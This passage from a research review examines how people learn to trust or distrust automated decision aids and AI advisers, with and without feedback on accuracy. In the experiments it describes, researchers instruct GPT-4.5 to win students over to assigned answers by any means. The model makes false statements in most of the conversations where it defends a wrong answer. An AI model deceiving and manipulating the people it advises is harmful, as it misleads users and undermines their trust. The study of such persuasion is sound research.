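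The meta-analysis also provides a check on studies that report only agreement. In studies that recorded whether participants had verified the advice, blind following rose by 0.57 points for each point of overall accuracy, while in studies that did not, agreement rose by 0.79 points. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different sets of studies, but a rising baseline, which Schuler also warns about, would produce a difference in this direction.

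### First impressions and conspicuous mistakes

Yu and colleagues conclude that the first five trials are especially important in shaping trust, but their data show only that ratings had already separated by then. Each system's accuracy stayed constant through the block, so early and late trials gave a participant the same information, and the experiment couldn't show whether a bad start has a lasting effect.

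People's initial expectations of an aid seem to affect their estimates of its reliability more than their behaviour. Barg-Walkow and Rogers told participants in a simulated warehouse that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, when it was 75% reliable for everyone. According to Zhang and colleagues, participants told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, and those told 90% gave more accurate estimates. But Schuler reports that what participants were told did not affect compliance or reliance, both of which rose during the experiment.

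High expectations could also make mistakes more damaging. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may underestimate imperfect aids because they believe machines ought to be flawless, a belief researchers call the "perfect automation" schema. They cite an early study of diagnostic aids by Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang (2001) as evidence that people underestimate such aids, and that they might still diagnose problems better with one than without it. The glass factory inspectors don't fit this account very well. By the end, they estimated the accuracy of the 70%, 80% and 90% systems quite closely, and they didn't abandon the imperfect systems that worked reasonably well, even though they had just practised with a perfect one.

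Zhang and colleagues cite research in which an aid's failures on easy tasks reduced trust and reliance more than its failures on hard ones, because people noticed the easy failures more. This effect should be strongest when people get no feedback, since errors on easy cases may then be the only ones they can detect. With feedback after every trial, they can see all of the errors, although they might still reasonably conclude that a machine that fails on easy cases is badly made.

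The type of error may also matter. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey, described by Schuler, reducing the share of true alarms from 90% to 70% lowered blind compliance (acting on alarms without checking) by roughly 25%. Reducing the share of correct silences from 98% to 93% had about the same effect on blind reliance (trusting silences without checking). Gérard and Manzey attributed the stronger reaction to wrong silences to a wish to avoid missing something. However, false alarms had become three times as common and wrong silences three and a half times as common. If people respond to the proportional increase in errors rather than the change in percentage points, the two reactions are about equal. Schuler's meta-analysis found no significant difference in people's sensitivity to the two kinds of error when they followed the aid blindly.

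### When accuracy changes

A running count of mistakes becomes misleading if the system improves or deteriorates. If an aid started at 50% accuracy and gained ten points after every 50 trials until it reached 100%, someone who gave equal weight to all 300 outcomes would estimate its accuracy at 75%. They would reach the same estimate for an aid that fell from 100% to 50% in the same steps. To track either aid's current accuracy, a person has to give recent outcomes more weight.

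Strickland and colleagues (2024) discuss models of learning from outcomes, which predict how a person's estimate of a system's accuracy should change each time they see whether an automated decision was correct. People don't necessarily learn as an ideal observer would. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual-reality study, found that people's perception of changes in a robot's reliability diverged from what the underlying outcome probabilities would predict.

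In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked participants to identify the dominant colour in an image with the help of an aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another. Trust started high in the declining group and fell with the aid's accuracy, but it also fell in the group whose aid was improving. A poor start may have prevented trust from developing, and participants may not have been able to tell that the aid was getting better. When participants' confidence in their own abilities rose, the aid's reliability had more influence on their trust.

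Performance followed the aid's accuracy in both groups, so the researchers inferred that participants in the improving group still depended on the aid even as they trusted it less and less. The inference is sound, since people who ignored the aid completely would not have benefited from it, but the result doesn't show that participants' reliance increased. By the formula above, a person who gave the aid's answer in a constant 40% of cases would be right 20 percentage points more often with a perfect aid than with one that was 50% accurate.

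In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) repeated the comparison with a direct measure of reliance. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, in a ratio of 51 to 49, then saw the aid's recommendation and gave a final answer. Of the 80 people analyzed, half worked with an aid that improved over six blocks of 50 trials and half with one that declined. In this experiment, trust stayed flat in both groups.

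The switch rate rose by about 2 points per block with the improving aid and fell by about 3 points per block with the declining one. Over the whole experiment, it changed by 10 to 15 points while the aid's accuracy changed by 50. Neither trend was significant on its own, but the difference between them was. Some of the change may only reflect people noticing their own mistakes on a second look, since they are wrong more often when a more accurate aid disagrees with them.

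These results give little support to the idea that first impressions fix how much people rely on a system. Both groups worked with all six levels of accuracy, in opposite orders. If starting with an accurate aid had made people rely on it more throughout, the group that began with the perfect aid should have had a higher average switch rate, but it didn't. With 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

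The adjustment was much weaker than in the drone experiment, probably because participants didn't find out whether they were right. Holland and colleagues describe no feedback in the main trials and suggest that users lacked the feedback they needed to judge their own performance. They present the timing of the advice as the main difference from the experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, so participants in that experiment probably had no feedback either. Without feedback, the main sign that an aid was improving would have been that its advice matched their own judgments more often. Someone who judged 70% of the images correctly would have agreed with the aid half the time when it was no better than chance and 70% of the time when it was perfect.

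## Experiments in which users get no feedback

A person who never learns the right answer can still compare the system's answers with their own. Suppose the airport stops telling Ruth what the searches turn up. If she judges each bag before looking at the aid's label, she can count how often they agree. If her errors are independent of the aids', she will agree with the better aid on 70% of bags and with the weaker one on 55%. Since she is usually right, the aid that agrees with her more often is probably the better one.

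### What agreement can reveal

If Ruth knows her unaided accuracy, h, she can turn her baseline match rate, m₀, into an estimate of the aid's accuracy. Rearranging the baseline formula gives

r = (m₀ − (1 − h)) / (2h − 1)

With h = 0.75, agreement of 70% implies that the aid is right (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 90% of the time, and agreement of 55% implies 60%.

The method works worse for people who are worse at the task, who are also the people who most need a system's help. Someone who judges 60% of bags correctly would agree with the two aids on 58% and 52% of bags, a difference of only 6 points. At h = 0.5, the person would agree with every aid half the time, so the agreement rate doesn't show which aid is more accurate.

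Ruth also has to be right about her own ability. If she believed she was right 90% of the time, she would put the aids' accuracy at 75% and 56%. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, discuss the extreme case of a person who takes the agreement rate as the adviser's accuracy. Unless they never make a mistake, this person underestimates every adviser who does better than chance. They also can't discover that an adviser is better than they are, because with independent errors the agreement rate never exceeds their own accuracy.

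Even with the right value of h, Ruth needs a lot of bags. After 40 bags, the standard error of an agreement rate (its typical chance variation) is about 7.5 points, so rates of 70% and 55% are two standard errors apart. That is enough to tell them apart if she knows which two rates to expect. If she has to estimate both rates from her own counts, she needs about 80 bags at each desk. With feedback on every bag, she would need about 15.

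She can learn faster by paying attention to the bags she feels sure about. Suppose again that she is 95% sure on half the bags and 55% sure on the rest, and that she is right at those rates. On the bags she is sure about, she agrees with the better aid 86% of the time and with the weaker one 59% of the time. On the others, the rates are 54% and 51%. About ten bags she is sure about are as informative as 40 bags of both kinds together. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people do something like this without feedback, lowering their opinion of an adviser more when it contradicts an answer they were confident in.

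All of this fails if the person and the system make the same mistakes. If their mistakes overlap as much as possible, Ruth's baseline is 85% at both desks, and the formula gives each aid an accuracy of 120%, which is impossible.

### Evidence that people use agreement

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000). Participants guessed the years of historical events and saw an adviser's best guess with a range around it. They could adapt to the quality of the advice without feedback, and Yaniv and Kleinberger proposed three possible reasons. A very wide range suggests that the adviser is unsure. An implausible guess, such as 1450 for the signing of the US constitution, suggests that the adviser is ignorant. A plausible guess, such as 1778, might jog a participant's own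 memory of the period and so seem credible. A screener who sees only a "threat" or "clear" label has none of these clues.

Pescetelli and Yeung tested the idea with two-option questions. In their first experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which held more. The software adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. Participants then heard an adviser's opinion, presented as a recorded voice with a photograph, and could revise their answer and their confidence. Two of the four advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. One adviser in each pair sounded sure only when right, while the other's confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Half the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong.

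Participants without feedback changed their confidence more in response to the accurate advisers (p = 0.01) and to those whose confidence was informative (p = 0.005). Their ratings of the advisers differed in the same direction, but not significantly. Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between the groups with and without feedback, though with 23 people in each group they could easily have missed one.

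The result is impressive given how weak a signal of accuracy agreement was. By the formula, participants would have agreed with an 80% adviser on about 63% of trials and with a 60% adviser on about 54%. Even after 100 trials with each adviser, a participant who only counted agreements would have ranked the 80% adviser below the 60% one about one time in ten.

In this experiment, the more accurate advisers also agreed with participants more often, so using agreement as a guide led people to the more accurate advisers. A second experiment, with 46 other participants, separated accuracy from agreement. One adviser was 80% accurate but agreed with participants only 60% of the time, because it disagreed mostly when they were wrong. Another was 60% accurate but agreed 80% of the time, because it made the same mistakes they did. Of the other two advisers, one was high on both measures and one was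 low on both.

Without feedback, participants' trust ratings depended on how often an adviser agreed with them and showed no effect of accuracy. Changes in their confidence also depended mainly on agreement, with a weaker effect of accuracy (p = 0.05). That weaker effect may have arisen without participants learning which advisers were accurate. The accurate adviser who often disagreed did so mostly when participants were wrong, and people are usually less confident when they are wrong, so participants' confidence may have been easier to change on those trials. With feedback, participants paid more attention to accuracy but still favoured the advisers who agreed with them.

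Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, studied which advisers people choose to consult. Their nine experiments, with 360 participants in the final analysis, used the dots task and a history quiz about 20th-century events. Participants first worked with two advisers in turn, then chose between them on each trial. On the dots task, after 60 trials with each adviser and no feedback, participants showed a small but reliable preference for the more accurate adviser, choosing one who was 80% accurate over one who was 60% accurate 57% of the time.

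In the history quiz, participants had only 15 trials with each adviser. They chose the more accurate adviser 45% of the time without feedback, which was not significantly different from chance, and 67% of the time with feedback. The failure without feedback is unsurprising, because an adviser's agreement with a participant was a weak sign of its accuracy. Participants were right on only 59% of questions, so the 80% adviser agreed with them on about 55% of questions and the 59% adviser on about 52%. Telling those rates apart by two standard errors would take about 700 questions.

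In Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments, participants without feedback also preferred advisers who agreed with them more often, choosing them 61% of the time on the dots task and 63% in the quiz. Between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one, they showed no overall preference, though individuals ranged from always choosing one to always choosing the other. With feedback, participants chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time. The experiments measured whom people wanted to hear from rather than whose advice they would follow, but the results are close to Pescetelli and Yeung's.

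Designers can disclose a system's accuracy so that users don't have to guess it. Jones and colleagues cite Lu and Yin (2021) among researchers who found that people rely more on systems described as more accurate.

### Conversations with an AI adviser

Jones and colleagues expected people to judge a conversational AI adviser at least partly without feedback, because a conversation contains much more information than a label. Their first two experiments provided little support for this.

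In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the water level in a pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. Students got 49% right, about the same as guessing. They then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor", in fact OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, and answered each one again. The instructions warned that the advisor might not always be correct.

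The researchers assigned the model an answer to argue for in each conversation and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time (the helpful record), half the time (the mixed record) or never (the unhelpful record). The student had felt very sure about these four questions, and had answered two correctly and two incorrectly. The model agreed with the student on two of the four. The fifth conversation covered a question about which the student had felt unsure, and the model always disagreed with the student. The main outcome was whether the student then switched to the model's answer.

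In this experiment, students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of students whose adviser had been helpful switched answers, compared with 80% of those whose adviser had a mixed record and 61% of those whose adviser had been unhelpful. The difference between the helpful and unhelpful groups was statistically significant, but the mixed group did not differ significantly from either. Students' confidence did, however, move significantly further towards the helpful adviser's answer than towards the mixed adviser's.

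These students were close to guessing, so the 61% switch rate after four errors in a row is less alarming than it looks. Jones and colleagues estimate from the students' stated confidence that about 40% would have switched by chance. Distrusting the unhelpful adviser was reasonable, but it could not be expected to make anyone's final answer more accurate, because on the last question the adviser argued for the right answer about half the time whatever its record.

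The second experiment repeated the procedure with 128 other students but gave them no feedback. The switch rates were 90%, 88% and 89%, so an adviser that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time.

The table gives the switch rates in the final conversation for all four experiments. Dashes mark records that an experiment did not include.

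| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
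| 4: human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

### What the students could have worked out

In the second experiment, students could not judge an adviser by how often it agreed with them, because every adviser agreed with them on exactly two of the first four questions, regardless of its accuracy. The helpful adviser agreed with their two correct answers and contradicted their two wrong ones, while the unhelpful adviser did the reverse. Students had felt about equally sure of all four answers, so weighting agreement by confidence would not have helped them tell the advisers apart. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this design may have removed the cue that participants in the earlier studies could use.

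Even if the researchers had not fixed the rate of agreement at half, how often an adviser agreed with a student would have been a poor guide to the adviser's accuracy. The researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong, and 45% of the answers that students gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. If the researchers had picked confident answers at random, a perfect adviser would have agreed with about 55% of them and an adviser that was always wrong with about 45%. Students would have needed about 100 conversations each to separate those rates by two standard errors, but each had only four. Agreement would be far more useful in a field where people's confident answers are usually right.

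The only evidence left to students was the conversations themselves, and they did respond to it. In the first conversation, before the adviser had any record, students who disagreed with it switched 88% of the time when it argued for the truth and 54% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. Over the first four conversations, students who disagreed with the helpful adviser switched 83% of the time, and those who disagreed with the unhelpful one switched 53% of the time. So students resisted false claims to some extent on questions they felt sure about.

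This resistance did not carry over to the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep an answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. The small amount of evidence may explain this equally well. Each student disagreed with the adviser on two of the first four questions. With switch rates of 83% and 53%, the group that switched less was left with only about 0.6 more unresolved disagreements per student, on average. A student who still disagreed with the adviser on about one question in four had little reason to dismiss it.

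Combining results from all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true claims were about 17 points more persuasive than false ones when people had been 90% confident in their first answer, but only about 1 point more persuasive at 50% confidence. This was mainly because people who had started out right were much harder to persuade when they were more confident. Students felt unsure about the last question in the second experiment, so the conversation was least likely to expose a falsehood there.

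### What the students said about the adviser

After the last conversation, students rated the adviser on seven-point scales. In the first two experiments, they distinguished between the advisers better in their ratings than in their behaviour.

| Average rating | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often it was wrong | Yes | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| How often it was wrong | No | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
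| How reliable it was | Yes | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| How reliable it was | No | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Without feedback, students still thought that the helpful adviser had been wrong less often than the mixed and unhelpful ones, but they didn't distinguish between those two. Their reliability ratings for the three advisers did not differ significantly. Students may have noticed something about the quality of the advice. Jones and colleagues also raise the possibility that students judged each adviser by how often they remembered ending up in disagreement with it.

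Feedback did not help students understand why the adviser was wrong. Someone had instructed the unhelpful adviser to argue for wrong answers, but students who had this adviser rated that explanation (5.9) almost the same as the explanation that it had made mistakes (5.7).

### Talking people out of a correct answer

The first two experiments took place at different times and ended with a question on which students were easy to persuade. The third, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and made persuasion harder. Its last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was a mistake.

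With feedback, 67% of students switched to the helpful adviser's answer and 21% to the unhelpful adviser's. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not significant. A rough 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 10 points in favour of the helpful adviser to 30 points in favour of the unhelpful one. An adviser's record may therefore have had a small effect without feedback, but not one close to the 46 points seen with feedback.

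Feedback protected students from the unhelpful adviser but made them more likely to follow the helpful one when it was wrong. After seeing the helpful adviser be right four times, two-thirds of these students gave up a correct answer that they had been almost certain of. Their reliance was sensible given the adviser's record, but many students without feedback avoided the error.

Instead of having a conversation, half of the students in this experiment saw a single line, attributed to "The LLM Assistant", that gave its answer without reasons. These hints were much less persuasive than conversations, with a switch rate of 17% compared with 42%. Feedback affected how students responded to hints too. With feedback, 25% of students switched after helpful hints and 6% after unhelpful ones. Without feedback, the rates were 19% and 16%.

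Jones and colleagues conclude that students may have been learning how far to trust a signal, much as they would with a warning light, rather than developing a relationship with the adviser. The evidence for this depends on how the effect is measured. In percentage points, the record made a bigger difference in conversations (46 points) than with hints (19 points). In terms of odds, which the main test used, the test did not detect a difference between the two effects. The difference in confidence changes was barely significant (p = 0.049). The experiment doesn't settle whether conversation makes a good record more persuasive.

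### Whether trust starts high

Jones and colleagues argue that people begin with high trust in AI advisers and lose it when they see errors, rather than gaining it when the adviser does well. The second experiment supports this, since students who had no feedback switched about 90% of the time. But that rate had little room to rise, so the experiment could hardly have shown an effect of seeing the adviser do well.

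The third experiment left more room for switching to increase, and a good record seems to have raised it about as much as a bad record lowered it. Students without feedback switched 44% of the time overall. With feedback, the rate was 23 points higher for the helpful adviser and 23 points lower for the unhelpful one. The fourth experiment gives weaker evidence that a good record increases trust. Jones and colleagues compared the AI adviser's first conversation with its last after a helpful record, in conditions where it argued for the truth about as often as not. The switch rate rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041), but another version of the comparison gave a weaker result (p = 0.098). People probably start out fairly trusting, but the claim that they don't gain trust looks too strong.

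### Human advisers

For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online, 263 of whom took advice by text message from either GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, or another participant. All of them got feedback, and the adviser had either a helpful or a mixed record. As in the third experiment, the last question was one they had felt confident about, but the adviser argued for the correct answer about half the time.

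With an AI adviser, participants switched 90% of the time after a helpful record and 55% of the time after a mixed one. With a human adviser, the rates were 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly. Participants had the same correct answers to learn from with both kinds of adviser, so feedback alone was not enough to make them respond to the adviser's record.

The human advisers may have made their good records less convincing by arguing badly. Like the AI, they had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, and on 48% of questions it was not the one they had first chosen. When the assigned answer was right, they often had little idea why, and they made false statements in 35% of those conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One participant wrote that helium lets a balloon "defy gravity". Someone who hears a bad argument for an answer that turns out to be right might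 think the adviser was lucky.

People also followed the AI more often overall. Across all five questions, including those on which the adviser agreed from the start, 83% of final answers matched GPT-5's position and 65% matched the human adviser's. GPT-5 wrote messages about four times as long and used more mathematics and scientific principles, which is a better explanation than a preference for machine advice as such. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had. Those with a human adviser guessed no better than chance (53% thought it was an AI), and their guess made no detectable difference to whether they switched.

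Every group in this experiment got feedback, so the experiment can't show whether people would judge a human adviser's record any better than an AI's without being told the correct answers.

### From these conversations to everyday use

All the rates in the table are switch rates after disagreement, and match rates would vary less. If an adviser agrees with someone half the time, and the person always keeps an answer that the adviser supports, the match rate is 50% plus half the switch rate. The first experiment's switch rates of 95%, 80% and 61% would become match rates of about 98%, 90% and 81%. A company that recorded only how often users accepted its system's answers would see a difference of only 17 points between an adviser that was always right and one that was always wrong, even when users got feedback. In the second experiment, the match rates would all be 94% or 95%.

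GPT-4.5, which played the advisers, was also instructed to build rapport and win the student over by any means, and it made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which it defended a false answer. An ordinary system has no such instructions and may give in when a user objects to a mistake. Despite its instructions, GPT-4.5 occasionally abandoned a false answer in the first three experiments, and students then rarely switched to that answer. But the instruction to persuade can't fully explain why records had no effect without feedback, because the one-line hints made no arguments and their record had no detectable effect either.

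Students had no financial reason to get the answers right, and in the first experiment they typically spent little more than a minute on a conversation. Someone deciding on a medical treatment might get feedback by checking the advice against other sources. People also use the same assistant for months, including on subjects they know well. A user who is right about 95% of the facts in their own field would agree with a 90% accurate assistant on 86% of two-option questions in that field, and with a 60% accurate one on 59%. The user could tell the two apart after about ten questions. That judgement would apply outside the user's field only if the assistant were equally accurate there.

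## What users report about a system's accuracy

In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who got no feedback followed all the advisers about equally often, but they rated the helpful one as wrong less often. People may therefore know that one system is better without relying on it more. To check this, researchers ask participants to rate their trust in a system or to estimate its accuracy as a percentage. Some also ask participants how good they are at the task, because relying on a system makes sense only when it is more likely than the person to be right.

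### The right order and the right number

A person can rank two systems correctly and still be wrong about the accuracy of both. If Ruth took each aid's rate of agreement with her as its accuracy, she would estimate 70% for the 90% aid and 55% for the 60% aid. She would give the 90% aid a higher trust rating, but her switch rate would be zero at both desks because both estimates are below her own 75% accuracy.

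*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) distinguishes the sensitivity of users' estimates from their calibration, and examines both while varying how long people use a decision aid and how easy its errors are to notice. Varying both is useful because longer use gives people a bigger sample, which helps them rank aids by accuracy, but doesn't correct for errors they never notice. If Ruth notices only half of each aid's errors, the 90% aid will seem 95% accurate and the 60% aid 80% accurate, however many bags she handles. She would rank the aids correctly but overestimate both, and the gap between them would seem to be 15 points instead of 30.

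### Trust ratings

People can rank systems by accuracy very quickly when they can judge the results for themselves. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) had 30 people use three music recommenders. Before each ten-second excerpt, the recommender predicted whether the listener would like or dislike it. The listeners had already rated the songs, so the researchers could make one recommender right 80% of the time, another 50% and the third 20%, without telling the listeners. After every tenth excerpt, listeners rated their trust from 1 to 9.

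The average ratings were in the right order from the first ten excerpts, and they didn't change detectably after that. This was an easy test because the recommenders would have been right about eight, five and two times in those ten excerpts, and listeners know whether they like a song.

The ratings followed accuracy rather than usefulness. Listeners trusted the 20% recommender least, although only the 50% one was useless to someone willing to reverse its predictions. Cheung and colleagues argue that people implicitly learned to reverse the 20% recommender's predictions, because their learning model assigned a higher expected enjoyment to songs after a "dislike" prediction. But those expectations were simulated, and the model learns from predictions and outcomes, so it could have learned the reversal even if a listener hadn't.

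The recommenders also differed much more in how much listeners trusted them than in how much they influenced listeners' ratings. A "dislike" prediction lowered the ratings of songs that listeners liked by 0.78 points on a nine-point scale, and a "like" prediction raised the ratings of disliked songs by 0.55 points. In the main analysis, Cheung and colleagues found no sign that these effects depended on the recommender's accuracy. They found a difference only after adjusting each song's rating for the rating it received with the 50% recommender. "Dislike" predictions then lowered ratings by about a quarter of a point more with the 80% recommender than with the 20% one. The listeners had no decision to make, so influence on enjoyment isn't quite reliance, but someone who saw only the trust ratings would have expected a larger difference in influence.

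Trust ratings are less dependable when accuracy changes. Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust fell even while an aid was improving, possibly because participants lacked feedback. But *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes a similar experiment in which participants got immediate feedback, and their trust still did not follow the aid's changing accuracy. Their performance did, but that would happen even if they always gave the aid the same weight.

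Ratings also vary with the person who gives them. In loan-decision experiments that He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) report in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, a general propensity to trust automated systems was the only user characteristic found to be important for both trust and reliance. A six out of nine from a trusting person may be weaker evidence of accuracy than a five from a sceptic. Comparing one person's ratings of several systems, as in the music experiment, is therefore safer than comparing different people's ratings.

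### Estimates before and after use

People tend to overestimate the accuracy of algorithms they haven't used. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner asked a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany how many errors algorithms make when they predict credit default, repeat offending, a job applicant's suitability or health behaviour. Most respondents guessed too low, and they were willing to accept even fewer errors than they guessed. Their answers about human experts did not differ consistently from their answers about algorithms, so the optimism wasn't specific to algorithms.

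Experience often lowers such expectations. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), participants gave feedback to a system and estimated its accuracy in each of three rounds. Their estimates were lower in the third round than in the first. Those who gave interactive feedback took a more negative view of how the system had changed than those who gave binary feedback, but the two groups' answers to statements about trust did not differ significantly.

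Three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues (2022), with 260 undergraduates, provide the most detailed record of how users' estimates of a system's accuracy change. Students classified ships into six types using a set of rules, rated their confidence, saw an aid's recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the correct answer and estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be right. Each student did this 120 to 160 times, so the researchers could follow the estimates from one recommendation to the next.

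The aid's accuracy usually changed without warning. In one experiment, it was 90% or 60% for the first 40 ships, then 75%. In another, it alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 ships for two of the groups. In the remaining experiment, the researchers told students that the aid had been 90% accurate in the past. Its accuracy stayed at that level for 40 ships, fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for the next 40, and then recovered.

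On average, students' estimates moved towards the aid's true accuracy but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. Some lag is unavoidable, because nobody can tell from a single mistake that an aid has deteriorated. The aid's most recent performance had a large effect on the estimates, and a student who weighted every outcome equally would have lagged more.

A simple learning rule gives more weight to recent outcomes. After each recommendation, the person moves their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the outcome, counting a correct recommendation as 100% and a wrong one as zero. If the fraction is a tenth, someone who thinks an aid is 90% accurate raises the estimate by 1 point after a correct recommendation and lowers it by 9 points after a wrong one. At 60%, the changes are 4 points up and 6 points down. The estimate follows changes in accuracy fairly quickly, but it fluctuates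 even when accuracy is constant, and will typically be off by about 7 points for a 90% aid and 11 points for a 60% aid.

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people tried to recognise images they had seen earlier, with an aid's help, over 40 trials. The aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did, which is a common finding. This need not be an error of judgement, since the learning rule also produces it whenever a person thinks the aid is right more than half the time. The study also found two biases that do look like errors of judgement: an outcome bias (judging the aid by how things turned out) and a contrast effect (judging an event against what came before it).

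Underestimates need similar caution, because the response scale can produce them. For an aid that is right 95% of the time, a guess can be at most 5 points too high but as much as 95 points too low, so careless answers pull the average down. The slider that Hutchinson and colleagues used started at 50%. A student who believed an aid was 90% accurate but left the slider untouched on a fifth of the trials would have an average estimate of 82%. A later analysis of the estimates excluded anyone who gave the default answer more than half the time, but students who gave it less often could still be in the data.

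Users may be unable to notice small changes in accuracy. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses when 60 people first reported that an aid had deteriorated, over periods of up to 100 trials. The aid started at 75% or 90% accuracy, which then fell by 0, 5 or 10 percentage points without any announcement. A 5-point loss adds about five errors in 100 trials, but if errors occur at random, their number typically varies by three to five even when accuracy is constant. Someone who kept a perfect count could easily miss the loss or report one that never happened. Reports of deterioration are therefore hard to interpret without the no-loss condition, which shows how often people report deterioration in an aid that hasn't changed.

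### Being told instead of finding out

A designer could avoid all of this by stating the system's accuracy. In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues point out that participants in most research learn an aid's reliability by experience, although in practice someone could often just describe it to them. Research on other decisions has repeatedly found that people choose differently when they learn the odds from a description than from experience. Chen and colleagues designed a study to look for the same difference in responses to phishing warnings, which alert people to fraudulent websites or messages. They planned to compare trust in the warnings, compliance with them and decision quality.

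Such a gap can arise because small samples often contain no rare events. About 36% of people who see 20 recommendations from a 95% accurate aid will see no mistakes. They might reasonably think the aid is close to perfect, whereas anyone who has read the accuracy figure knows to expect a mistake eventually.

Yin and colleagues (2019) compared stated with observed accuracy in an experiment that He and colleagues summarise in their paper on loans. Participants predicted whether someone would want to see a date again, saw a system's prediction, and could then change their answer. When no accuracy was stated, their final answers matched the system's in about 75% of cases, and they switched to its answer in 30% of the cases where they had initially disagreed. Stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% changed neither rate. Stating 90% or 95% raised agreement, but only to about 80%.

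The 5-point rise in final agreement understates the effect. Assuming nobody abandoned an answer that the system supported, participants initially disagreed with the system in about 36% of cases. They would have to switch in about 44% of those cases, instead of 30%, for final agreement to reach 80% from the same starting point.

It may also have been reasonable to treat stated accuracies of 60% and 70% alike. A person who expects to be right on 80% of dates should keep their own answer against either system and start to defer between 70% and 90%, which is where agreement rose. The threshold rule can't easily explain why participants still kept their own answer in more than half of their disagreements with a system they had been told was 90% or 95% accurate, since they would have needed to be extremely confident in their judgments about strangers' dates.

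Stated accuracy no longer had an effect once participants learned, midway through, how accurate the system had been on the cases they had seen. If the stated figure comes from thousands of cases, 20 new ones should hardly change someone's estimate of the system's accuracy, because chance alone moves the observed accuracy of a 90% system by about 7 points either way in a sample of that size. People seem to give their own small sample too much weight, although some may have suspected that the stated figure was wrong or didn't apply to their cases.

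How someone presents a track record may matter too. A study of logic puzzles by He and colleagues describes an experiment by You and others, in which people's preference for algorithmic advice declined when they saw a series of performance figures instead of one average. The experimenters attributed the decline to the extra mental effort, but a series also shows individual failures, which an average hides.

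### Disclosing false alarms

Telling users about a system's accuracy can raise their trust in it even when the information is unfavorable. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked 70 adults to find mines in sonar images of the seabed, half of which contained a mine. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Each participant used the aid at two settings, and the researchers told half of the participants whether the false-alarm rate was high or low and gave them the figure. Participants received no feedback after the training block.

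| Setting | False alarms | Missed mines | Alarms that were right | Silences that were right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low false-alarm rate | 6 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 87% | 80% | 83% |
| High false-alarm rate | 12 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 79% | 88% | 83% |

Informed participants trusted the aid more than uninformed ones did (p = 0.040). Neither group's trust differed significantly between the two settings, although Knocton and colleagues had expected participants to trust the aid less at the setting with more false alarms. The aid was equally accurate at both settings, so equal trust was reasonable unless false alarms mattered more to participants than missed mines.

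The increase in trust is harder to attribute to better knowledge of the aid, because the instructions misstated its false-alarm rate. They gave the rate as 12% or 24% of trials, but these were percentages of the trials without a mine. Anyone who took the instructions literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as there were. Informed participants may have trusted the aid more because someone had been open with them about its faults, or because its mistakes no longer surprised them. Their higher trust did not help them find mines. With the aid, participants were right on 81% to 82% of images, compared with 84% in a late block without it.

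Disclosure affected behaviour in a way that the trust ratings don't show. Uninformed participants reported mines more readily at the setting with more false alarms, while informed participants did so about equally at both settings. The aid flagged 57 images in 100 at that setting instead of 45, so a person who gave the aid the same weight at both settings would report more mines without noticing the change. The informed group may have discounted the extra alarms because they knew about them.

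### Misjudging one's own ability

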